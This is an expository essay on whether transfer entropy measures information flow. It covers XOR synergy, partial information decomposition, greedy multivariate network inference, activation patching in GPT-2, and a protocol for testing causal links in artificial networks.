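Knowing only one of two fair, independent bits doesn't help predict their XOR (1 if they differ, 0 if not), but knowing both determines it. In *Information Flows?*, Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield use two small XOR networks to argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. They take flow from X to Y to mean information now in Y that comes from X's past alone.

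### Two XOR networks

In the first network, X emits fair bits and Y combines X's last value with its own:

Yₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Yₜ

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Y's past alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Y's next value, and adding X's past removes it, so T(X→Y) is 1 bit. But the same calculation works in the other order. X's past alone also leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and adding Y's past removes it. The bit therefore belongs to neither series by itself, and James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overstates the flow from X.

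In the second network, X and Y both emit fair bits and a third unit combines them:

Zₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Yₜ

Here T(X→Z) and T(Y→Z) are both zero, and longer histories don't change this. A researcher who drew an arrow for every positive pairwise value would leave all three units unconnected. The conditional values T(X→Z | Y) and T(Y→Z | X) are 1 bit each, so they add up to 2 bits, although Z holds only 1.

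Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, reply that nobody should expect such values to add up. The total is correct if each source is conditioned only on those already counted:

H(Zₜ₊₁) = T(Y→Z) + T(X→Z | Y) = 0 + 1

Whichever source comes second gets the whole bit. They trace the problem to mutual information itself, which relates only two variables at a time.

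James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, but they object to calling that reduction a flow. In the first network, X does influence Y, because flipping X at any step flips Y at the next. The 1 bit therefore misleads only a reader who takes it as X's separate contribution. The second network is a bigger problem for anyone looking for connections, because the pairwise transfer entropy is zero for two actual inputs.

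### Why conditioning does not subtract

Conditioning on the other source raises the value from 0 to 1 bit, as in the background of rule 18, so conditioning must do more than remove that source's influence. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates what conditioning removes from what it adds. It divides the information that two sources A and B provide about a target C into four parts: redundant information R, which either source provides alone; unique information U from A; unique information U from B; and synergistic information S, which only the two together provide.

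I(A, B; C) = R + U(A) + U(B) + S

I(A; C) = R + U(A)

I(B; C) = R + U(B)

Subtracting the third line from the first gives the conditional mutual information:

I(A; C | B) = U(A) + S

Conditioning on B therefore removes the redundant information and adds the synergistic information. If A is X's past, B is Y's past and C is Y's next value, the last line is the transfer entropy:

T(X→Y) = unique information from X's past + synergistic information from both pasts

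Lagged mutual information is the sum of the unique and redundant parts. The one bit of transfer entropy is all unique if Y copies random bits from X, and all synergistic in the first XOR network. James and colleagues suggest that only the unique part should be called flow.

Williams and Beer explain the synergistic part in terms of control. Suppose a controller uses X to steer Y to a chosen value. If Y copies X, the controller only has to set X to that value, which engineers call open-loop control. If Y's next value is the XOR of X and Y's current value, the controller must first look at Y to decide whether to flip it, which is closed-loop control. Williams and Beer prove that perfect open-loop control is possible exactly when perfect control is possible using only the unique part, which they call state-independent transfer. The synergistic bit in the first network is therefore a real ability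 to control Y, but using it requires knowing Y's current state.

### No agreed measure of the parts

The first three equations contain four unknown parts, so one part has to be defined separately. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each outcome of the target, the information from whichever source provides less about that outcome, and then averaging over outcomes. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, mention another option, defining a source's unique information as the smaller of I(A; C) and I(A; C | B). The table applies both definitions to targets with two fair, independent input bits.

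| Target | Definition | Redundant, bits | Unique to each input, bits | Synergistic, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of the inputs | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of the inputs (1 only if both are 1) | Williams and Beer | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AND of the inputs | Kořenek and colleagues | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Both inputs, side by side | Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both inputs, side by side | Kořenek and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |

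The result in the fourth row drew early criticism because it implies that two independent bits carry the same information about a target made up of just those two bits. According to Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches without reaching a consensus, and no single measure can have all the properties they have asked for.

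*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives an example of such a conflict. The three properties are that no part is negative, that independent sources have no redundancy about a target that lists them, and that relabelling the target's values changes nothing. One existing measure has all three properties for two sources, but no measure can have them all for three. Suppose two sources are independent fair bits, the third is their XOR, and the target lists all three. Any two sources determine the target, so the last two properties imply that no pair has any redundancy. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, so without redundancy they would provide 3 bits in total, but the target holds only 2.

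This uncertainty affects results from real data. Williams and Beer decomposed the transfer entropy between the heart and breath signals that Schreiber had studied in a sleeping patient. They found no unique information in either direction, so all the transfer was synergistic. But their definition gives a source no unique information whenever the target's own past provides at least as much information about every outcome as the source does, which is likely for a signal as regular as breathing. Their better evidence for synergy is that the transfer from heart to breath varied with chest volume and was largest when the volume was low.

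### Setting one input, or both

If an experimenter sets only X in the second network, Z is still equally likely to take either value, because Y is random. The causal information flow from X to Z is therefore zero. If the experimenter also sets Y, Z equals either X or its opposite, depending on Y, and the flow is 1 bit. The same holds with X and Y swapped. These flows equal the pairwise and conditional transfer entropies, respectively, so intervening instead of observing does not solve the problem of dividing one bit between two sources. Treating X and Y as a single source and setting both gives 1 bit, the correct total.

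X can have a direct effect on Z but no total effect. Flipping X flips Z at every step, but half of these flips turn Z on and half turn it off, so they cancel in the average. Kořenek and colleagues find this contradictory, but direct and total effects are different quantities.

Exact cancellation requires exactly balanced inputs. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, considers an XOR gate whose inputs are each on with probability p. Switching one input from 0 to 1 changes the probability that the output is on by |1 − 2p|, which is 0 for p = 0.5 and 0.8 for p = 0.1. Jansma divides interventional effects into parts by a method modelled on partial information decomposition. For p = 0.5, the inputs' effect is entirely synergistic. For p = 0.1, their effect through the same gate is 0.8 redundant and 0.2 synergistic, because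 turning on either input usually turns on the output.

Pairwise transfer entropy also detects the influence when the inputs are unbalanced, but not always from the expected unit. If X is on half the time and Y is on 80% of the time, T(X→Z) is 0.28 bits and T(Y→Z) is still zero; X is informative about Z because Y is predictable.

### Patching units one at a time

Activation patching usually replaces one component at a time, which can double-count an influence or miss it. Suppose the inputs to an AND gate, X and Y, are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Putting the corrupted value of either input into the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0. These two effects add up to 2, but replacing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. Putting the clean value of only one input into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, while restoring both raises it to 1.

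Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that, for any component, the difference between the two directions is an interaction with the rest of the model:

interaction = clean output − output with only this component corrupted − output with only this component restored + corrupted output

For X in the AND gate, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The same quantity has been calculated for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the correct name. Restoring one head that writes the name raised the model's preference for the correct name by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting that head lowered the preference by only 0.29, ranking twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Most had almost no effect when restored alone, because their contribution depends on other heads.

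Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the preference for the correct name by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised this preference when the circuit was intact and lowered it when the circuit was corrupted.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches miss in an idealised case where the output is a polynomial of degree at most three in the patched activations. With two activations x and y, measured from their baselines, the polynomial has ten possible terms. Three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) are zero unless both activations change, so single patches cannot detect 30% of the terms. With five activations, the figure is 71.4%. An explanation of a circuit can therefore fit every single-patch result and still be wrong about what happens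 when two heads change together.

Patching pairs is not always enough either. If the output is 1 when an odd number of three fair inputs are on, then after setting any two of them, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that some standard scores for pairs of inputs are zero in this case, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ±1/4. They also tested ten GPT-2 heads in all 1,024 combinations of present and ablated. A head that attends to the previous token had an effect of −0.02 when added alone, but 0.44 in its most favourable combination. Testing every combination is not feasible for 144 heads.

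### Choosing what to condition on

Kořenek and colleagues propose to calculate transfer entropy with every possible conditioning set and keep the smallest value:

T*(X→Y) = minimum over all sets V of other candidate sources of I(X; Y | V)

where X may be one source or several. They call this optimally conditioned transfer entropy. A single XOR input gets min(0, 1) = 0, while the two inputs together get 1 bit. Instead of two arrows, the resulting graph has one "hyperlink" from the pair to the output.

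They tried this on a detailed simulation of a human neuron, in which a branch fires strongly when one of two inputs is active but not when both are. In 400 quarter-second windows, neither input alone had a detectable relation to the branch's firing, but the two together shared 0.46 bits of information with it.

A hyperlink does not always indicate joint influence. In the four-unit network of the previous section, the target copied W, and X was identical to W. If W and X are the only candidates, each gets zero because it adds no information once the other is known, while the pair gets 1 bit. XOR gives the same result, although here W acts on its own. The links also depend on the inputs' statistics. In the XOR where Y is on 80% of the time, X gains a link of its own even though the gate has not changed. The number of conditioning sets also doubles with each additional candidate, reaching 524,288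 for each single source when there are 20 candidates.

*Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (2024) searches for the conditioning sets that give the largest and smallest transfer entropy. The rise above the unconditioned value measures synergy, and the fall below it measures redundancy. This distinguishes the two cases, because conditioning raises the value from 0 to 1 for XOR and lowers it from 1 to 0 for the copies. To save time, the search adds one series at a time and stops when the next one changes the transfer entropy no more than a randomised series would. It would therefore miss the three-input example, where conditioning has an effect only when it includes both other inputs.

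### XOR gates in evolved circuits

How much this matters in practice depends on how often networks contain XOR-like units. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami investigated this in "digital brains", networks of 16 binary neurons connected by two-input logic gates. They evolved 100 populations for each of two tasks, running each population for 10,000 generations. In motion detection, a brain had to classify patterns on two sensors as movement in one direction, movement in the other, or neither. In sound localisation, it had to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the delay between its arrival at two ears. This produced 98 brains that performed motion detection perfectly and 71 that performed sound localisation perfectly.

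They first calculated how far the sum of the two pairwise transfer entropies falls short of the output's entropy for each of the 16 possible gates, assuming fair inputs. The shortfall is 1 bit for XOR and its negation, 0.19 bits for the eight AND-like and OR-like gates, and zero for the six gates that depend on one input or none. They then applied these figures to the essential gates, those whose removal made a brain perform worse.

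| Average per brain | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Essential gates | 5.23 | 7.13 |
| Information attributed correctly, bits | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Information misestimated, bits | 1.33 | 2.39 |
| Real links detected | 6.8 (73.1%) | 10.1 (78.7%) |
| False links | 19.0 (7.7% of unconnected pairs) | 45.1 (18.5% of unconnected pairs) |

The first three rows imply that about 0.7 essential gates per brain (roughly 14%) were XOR-like in motion detection and about 1.6 (roughly 22%) in sound localisation. XOR-like gates were therefore a minority in both tasks, but they accounted for more than half of the expected error.

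The last two rows come from recordings of the brains performing their tasks. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated transfer entropy between all pairs of neurons with k = l = 1, counted every value above zero as a link, and compared these links with the influences they had worked out from the wiring and logic. On average, the method missed only two or three links per brain, which they attribute to XOR-like and AND-like gates. False links were far more common. Only about a quarter of the reported links were real in motion detection, and fewer than a fifth in sound localisation.

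Most of these errors therefore have little to do with XOR. The brains are deterministic and the recordings covered every possible stimulus, so repeating a trial would have added no new information. The recordings contained 48 transitions between successive steps for motion and only 15 for sound. With 15 transitions, the average transfer entropy estimate for two unrelated binary units is roughly 0.1 bits, so a threshold of zero produces many false links. Shared sensory input can produce more false links.

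The low threshold may also explain why transfer entropy found a larger share of the real links in sound localisation, the task with more XOR-like gates. When chance makes many values positive, some real links will pass the test even if their gates mask the influence. The inputs in a working brain are also rarely fair and independent, so an XOR gate can produce pairwise values that the gate-by-gate calculation does not predict.

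## When transfer entropy is evidence about causes

Most of the links inferred from pairwise transfer entropy in the evolved digital brains were false, but other studies have used transfer entropy to recover the wiring of a simulated network almost perfectly. Their better results came from conditioning on other units, longer recordings, and networks that happened to meet the conditions under which transfer entropy reflects causes.

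### Three different conclusions

Suppose each unit computes its next value from the last values of certain units, plus noise that is independent of the past. A researcher records every unit and conditions the transfer entropy from X to Y on the last values of every unit except X. If X does not feed directly into Y, those values already include all of Y's inputs except the noise, so X adds no information and the transfer entropy is zero. A positive true value therefore means that X feeds directly into Y.

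A transfer entropy of zero is harder to interpret. If an arrow runs from X to Y, some change in X alters Y's distribution while the other units stay the same. Transfer entropy detects this only if the recording contains both values of X alongside the same values of the other units. If every combination of values occurs, zero rules out an arrow. In the network where W and X copy the same bit and Y copies W, the combination W = 0 and X = 1 never occurs, so transfer entropy does not detect the arrow from W to Y.

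| Condition | What can happen without it | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The recording includes every common driver | A hidden driver reaches X before Y, so X predicts Y | An arrow exists |
| The histories cover every delay | X gets credit for older values missing from the condition, or a slow influence goes unseen | Both |
| No unit acts on another within a time step | A same-step copy gives zero, or an influence through a same-step relay looks direct | Both |
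| The records are accurate | A copy of the true source predicts the target better than the faulty record does | Both |
| The probabilities stay the same over time | Drift makes unconnected units predict each other | An arrow exists |
| No source exactly duplicates another | Each copy hides the other's contribution | No arrow exists |
| No influence exactly cancels out | One XOR input looks irrelevant when the condition omits the other | No arrow exists |
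| The network visits enough different states | A short circuit never occurs near flammable material, so it seems harmless | No arrow exists |

In *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019) call two of these requirements by their standard names, causal sufficiency and faithfulness. Causal sufficiency means that the recording includes all common causes, and faithfulness rules out exact duplication and cancellation. They argue that noise makes exact duplication and cancellation unlikely, but this argument does not cover the many artificial units that have no noise.

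In the fully recorded network, conditioning on a longer history can never create a false causal arrow, but it can hide a real one, as it does when two units copy each other exactly.

Even when all the conditions hold, transfer entropy does not determine the strength of an arrow, because the number of bits also depends on the noise and on how often the source takes each value. But Janzing and colleagues' arrow strength is never below the conditional transfer entropy, so a large conditional transfer entropy means the arrow is strong by their measure. An arrow can also be strong by that measure when the conditional transfer entropy is small.

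### Causes first, then transfer

Lizier and Prokopenko advise establishing causes before measuring transfer, and they rank the ways to do so. They prefer intervention where it is possible. Otherwise, knowledge of the system's rules or a back-door adjustment of the recorded data may be enough. They rank conditional transfer entropy with a minimal history last.

Once the sources are known, the history should be as long as possible, because the purpose is now to separate what a target's own past supplies from what arrives from elsewhere. For a target without noise and with two sources, A and B, the uncertainty divides as follows:

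H(Yₜ₊₁) = I(Y past; Yₜ₊₁) + T(A→Y) + T(B→Y | A)

Lizier and Prokopenko call the first term on the right active information storage. In the periodic background of a cellular automaton, nearly all of the information is storage.

Causes have to come first because the sum balances for any list of units that together determine the target, even if the list includes units with no influence on it. If a researcher lists X before W in the copying network, the sum assigns the whole bit to X and none to W.

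### The greedy procedure

Conditioning on every other unit takes far more data than most recordings contain. Lizier and Prokopenko suggested building up the set of sources one at a time instead, but left the idea untested. Lizier and Rubinov (2013), in *Inferring effective computational connectivity using incrementally conditioned multivariate transfer entropy*, describe the goal as a minimal circuit model that can reproduce the recorded activity. The version by Novelli and colleagues treats each unit in turn as the target and has four steps:

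1. Select values from the target's own past. Add the value that tells most about the target's next value, then the one that adds most to it, and stop when the best remaining value fails a significance test.
2. Select past values of the other units in the same way, conditioning on everything selected so far.
3. Retest each selected source value given all the others, and remove those that no longer contribute.
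4. Test the remaining source values together. If they fail, report no sources for this target.

The procedure is called greedy because it takes the best next value at each step instead of comparing all possible sets.

Picking the best of many candidates favours those whose contributions are high by chance, so the significance test repeats the same selection on surrogates. With 100 units and five past values of each, a target has 495 candidate source values. The program makes a surrogate of every candidate, calculates each surrogate's contribution and keeps only the largest, repeating this 1,000 times. The best real candidate passes if its contribution exceeds almost all of these maxima. This controls the error rate over all 495 candidates without the millions of surrogates per pair that a Bonferroni correction would need.

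The third step removes units that were selected only because they correlate with the true sources. Suppose that A and B carry independent signals to Y, which adds them, and that C receives a noisy sum of the same signals but sends nothing to Y. C may be the best single predictor of Y, in which case the procedure selects it first. Once A and B have also been selected, C adds no further information about Y, and the third step removes it. Novelli and colleagues credit Sun and colleagues with proving that the procedure needs this step to converge to the true network.

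The procedure has the same problems with duplication and cancellation. If W and X are exact copies, it selects one of them arbitrarily and then rejects the other. If a target is the XOR of two fair, independent inputs, neither input provides any information about the target on its own, so the procedure selects neither. If one input is already in the set for some other reason, the procedure can detect the other.

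### Tests against known wiring

Simulations show how accurately these methods identify the connections between units. The results usually include precision, the share of reported links that are real, and recall, the share of real links that the method reports. Some also include specificity, the share of unconnected pairs for which the method reports no link.

Zheng's master's thesis, *Using Transfer Entropy to Understand Information Flow and Connectivity in Neural Networks* (2022), tested pairwise transfer entropy on two kinds of network. In the first, each unit's firing rate depends on a thresholded sum of its inputs, plus private noise and noise common to all units. With four units, a nearest-neighbour estimator recovered the connections, while a linear-Gaussian estimator also reported false links. With ten units, both estimators reported false links and missed real ones, although transfer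 entropy still tended to be higher where a direct connection existed.

A false link in a three-unit network led Zheng to a simpler model, in which units A and B influence each other, unit C is isolated, and all three receive the same noise. C's past helps to predict A because it reveals some of the noise that has just entered B and that B will pass on to A. The same holds for predicting B, with the roles of A and B swapped. Conditioning on the last value of the other connected unit would remove this effect, since the noise is independent from one step to the next.

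The second kind was a balanced network of spiking neurons, in which strong excitation and inhibition roughly cancel and each neuron fires almost at random. Here, transfer entropy was about the same for connected and unconnected pairs. Zheng explains that each neuron contributes only a tiny part of another's input. In a version with two layers, transfer entropy between groups of neurons did show which layer projected to the other.

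Zheng recommends treating only values above some threshold as signs of a causal link. This would remove many weak indirect links, but it can also keep the wrong source. When the record of W contains errors, the copy X, which isn't a cause, has a higher value than W.

Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator*, had more success with spiking neurons. They combined the greedy procedure with an estimator that uses the intervals between spikes instead of dividing time into bins. Each simulated network had 50 neurons with exactly five inputs each. When the neurons fired fairly independently and the target had fired 3,000 times, precision and recall were both close to 100%. With perfectly regular outside stimulation, which made the network deterministic, both were still around 90%.

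Synchrony made inhibitory connections harder to find. When all the neurons fire close together, an inhibitory neuron tends to spike along with its target, even though it acts to prevent the target's spikes. Detecting the inhibition requires conditioning on the target's excitatory inputs, which takes more data. In the more synchronous networks, a pairwise method found about 60% of the real links before false links began to dominate, while the greedy method found nearly all the real links and very few false ones.

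Five inputs per neuron is a favourable number because each input has a noticeable effect. A unit in an artificial network may have hundreds or thousands of inputs, which is closer to the case where Zheng's method failed.

Novelli and colleagues benchmarked the greedy procedure on random networks of 10 to 100 units with an average of three inputs each. One set had linear units with Gaussian noise, and the other had chaotic units with noise. With 10,000 time steps, the procedure's precision, recall and specificity each averaged over 98%. With less data, recall fell but precision stayed high. Precision is the most impressive of the three figures because a network of 100 units has about 300 links and 9,600 unconnected ordered pairs, so a specificity of 98% alone would allow 192 false links.

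More data improves the greedy procedure but can make the pairwise method worse. Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, compared the two on linear networks of 100 to 200 units. Pairwise precision was lower with 10,000 steps than with 1,000, especially where neighbouring units shared many inputs. Indirect links have small but nonzero transfer entropies, which become statistically significant in longer recordings. For two binary units with k = l = 1, for example, a 5% test requires an estimate of about 0.0043 bits with 1,000 steps and 0.00043 bits with 10,000. An indirect link with a transfer entropy of 0.001 bits would therefore usually be significant with 10,000 steps but not with 1,000.

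In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the pairwise method's errors gave some ordinary units more than ten times their real number of inputs, so the hubs no longer stood out. Pairwise values also depended on the pattern of connections around a pair, not just on the weight between its two units, which is another reason not to read them as connection strengths.

Novelli and Lizier then simulated 76 regions of the macaque brain with realistic wiring, nonlinear dynamics and delays. The greedy procedure still had higher precision than the pairwise method, but it did noticeably worse than in the linear networks. They suggest several reasons for this, including the recording interval of 15 milliseconds. The delays averaged 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 8, so some influences probably arrived within a single recorded step.

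Some errors would remain even with unlimited data. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that even sophisticated methods with complete recordings tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but not connected. This happens when the model used for inference differs from the network's real dynamics. Suppose that Y's next value is W² plus noise, and that X has no influence on Y but equals W² with a small error. If W is symmetric around zero, a linear test will detect an influence from X and none from W, however long the recording. A linear-Gaussian estimate of transfer entropy would make the same mistake, even though transfer entropy itself does not assume linearity, and estimates that use coarse bins can make similar ones.

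*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that unrecorded activity also introduces systematic errors into estimated connections when that activity is correlated over time, and that the errors are worse where the connections are stronger.

Das and Fiete suggest that a simple drive might reduce the bias by suppressing activity and pushing the circuit far from its usual state. Such a drive is an intervention, and it helps by putting the network in states it rarely visits when undisturbed.

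### Comparisons with ablation

In artificial networks, researchers can also test whether an information measure predicts what happens when they disable a unit. Two studies did this using measures of information about the network's input, rather than transfer entropy.

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with 20 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Their measure, relay information, is the information that a set of hidden units shares with both the correct digit and the network's answer, given the other hidden units. They compared an ordinary network with a composite of ten small networks, each of which used two hidden units to recognise one digit, so they knew which units in the composite were used to recognise which digit.

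They calculated relay information for every possible set of hidden units, about a million sets, and compared it with the effect of setting those units to zero. In a regression that also included the size of the set, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The sets are overlapping combinations of the same 20 units, so they are not independent tests, and the figures describe only two networks.

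The result was probably weaker in the ordinary network because that network spreads information widely. Many of its units carried relay information, but removing any one of them often had little effect because others carried the same information. A researcher who ablated units one at a time would have judged them unimportant.

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, asked whether information flow could guide the removal of an unwanted bias. Their measure starts with the information a unit carries about a chosen message, such as a person's sex. To include synergy, they condition this information on each set of units in the same layer and take the largest value. For a single connection, they multiply the result by the size of its weight.

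Researchers trained 100 small networks on artificial data and removed each connection in turn. Connections with a larger flow tended to have a larger effect on the output, but with a lot of scatter. Results on census data were similar. In a network for handwritten digits with five hidden layers, the relationship was very weak, possibly because removing one connection from a larger network changes little. Since the flow measure includes the connection's weight, the weight alone may also explain some of the relationship.

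The measure was still useful for choosing which units or connections to weaken. On the artificial data, gradually weakening those with the most information about the unwanted attribute, relative to their information about the correct answer, reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2.

Venkatesh and colleagues give two examples of why the match cannot be perfect. A unit may carry a lot of information about the message but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it doesn't change the output. Or a unit may carry no information about the message but act as a gate that determines whether another unit's signal gets through, so removing it changes how the output depends on the message. Transfer entropy from the gate to the next unit would detect the gate's influence better if it were conditioned on the other signal, because the gate's state then helps to predict the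 next unit's activity.

### A protocol for artificial networks

A researcher can record and set every unit in an artificial network, and so can use transfer entropy to find candidate causal links and patching to test them. A recurrent network of six binary units illustrates the procedure. Four of them form the copying network, in which W and X copy Z, and Y copies W. Of the other two, R emits a new fair bit at every step, and V is the XOR of the previous values of Z and R.

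Patching one source shows its effect on every target at once, so in a network of 1,000 units, 1,000 patches per input cover all 999,000 ordered pairs. If that much computation is feasible, screening single units with transfer entropy is unnecessary. Screening is more useful for groups of sources, because even groups of two give 499,500 combinations to patch.

To record the network's activity, an experimenter freezes the weights, runs the network on many independent inputs, saves the inputs and any random seeds, and sets aside some of the runs for the patching tests. The program's code shows which units can act on which, and whether they do so within a time step. If token positions serve as time in a transformer, the transfer entropy screen will miss influence between layers at the same position, so patching has to detect it.

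**Screening** applies the greedy procedure to each target, conditioning on the input's past. In the six-unit network with one past value per source, the procedure correctly finds that Z feeds W and X. It picks either W or X as a source for Y and finds no source for V.

Duplicates can be restored by retesting each rejected source without conditioning on the selected sources, and adding it to the candidates if it now passes. Both W and X are then candidates for Y.

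**Patching** means replacing the source's value at one step with its value from another run, leaving everything else alone, and comparing the target's next value with its value in the original run. If no unit affects another within a time step, this measures only the direct effect, because the change has no time to travel through other units. Patching W changes Y in the half of the runs where the replacement differs from the original bit. Patching X never changes Y, and patching Z changes Y only two steps later, through W.

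The original and patched runs must use the same random seed, so that R's bits are the same in both. Patching Z then changes V in half of the runs. Comparing averages would miss this effect, because V is on half the time with or without the patch.

In a trained network, few weights are exactly zero, so almost every patch will change the target slightly. The researcher should decide in advance how large a change, in the target's own units, counts as an effect. Because W and X never differ unless one is patched, patching W shows which unit Y depends on, not how the network behaves without intervention.

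If there are too many candidates to patch individually, the researcher can separate duplicates by disturbing all the units slightly and recording again. If W and X each flip independently in 5% of steps, T(W→Y | X) rises from zero to 0.45 bits, while T(X→Y | W) stays at zero. For continuous units, small independent noise serves the same purpose. The noise should be weak enough to leave the network's performance almost unchanged, as the smallest amount in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiment did.

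Patching a random sample of the rejected pairs as well helps estimate how many arrows the screen missed. In the six-unit network, this could reveal the arrows from Z and R to V. If 3 of 50 rejected pairs in a larger network show an effect, the estimated share is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%. Among nearly a million rejected pairs, 6% would be about 60,000 missed arrows. If many of the sampled pairs show an effect, the screen is unsuitable for that network.

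Sources need to be patched together if they duplicate each other or if one contributes only in combination with another. Patching one unit at a time can miss backup units that take over when the main ones fail.

To describe the transfer, we calculate transfer entropy only along the arrows that passed, conditioning on the target's other confirmed sources but not on copies of those sources. We report the bit that reaches V as belonging to Z and R together, because any division between them depends on their order.
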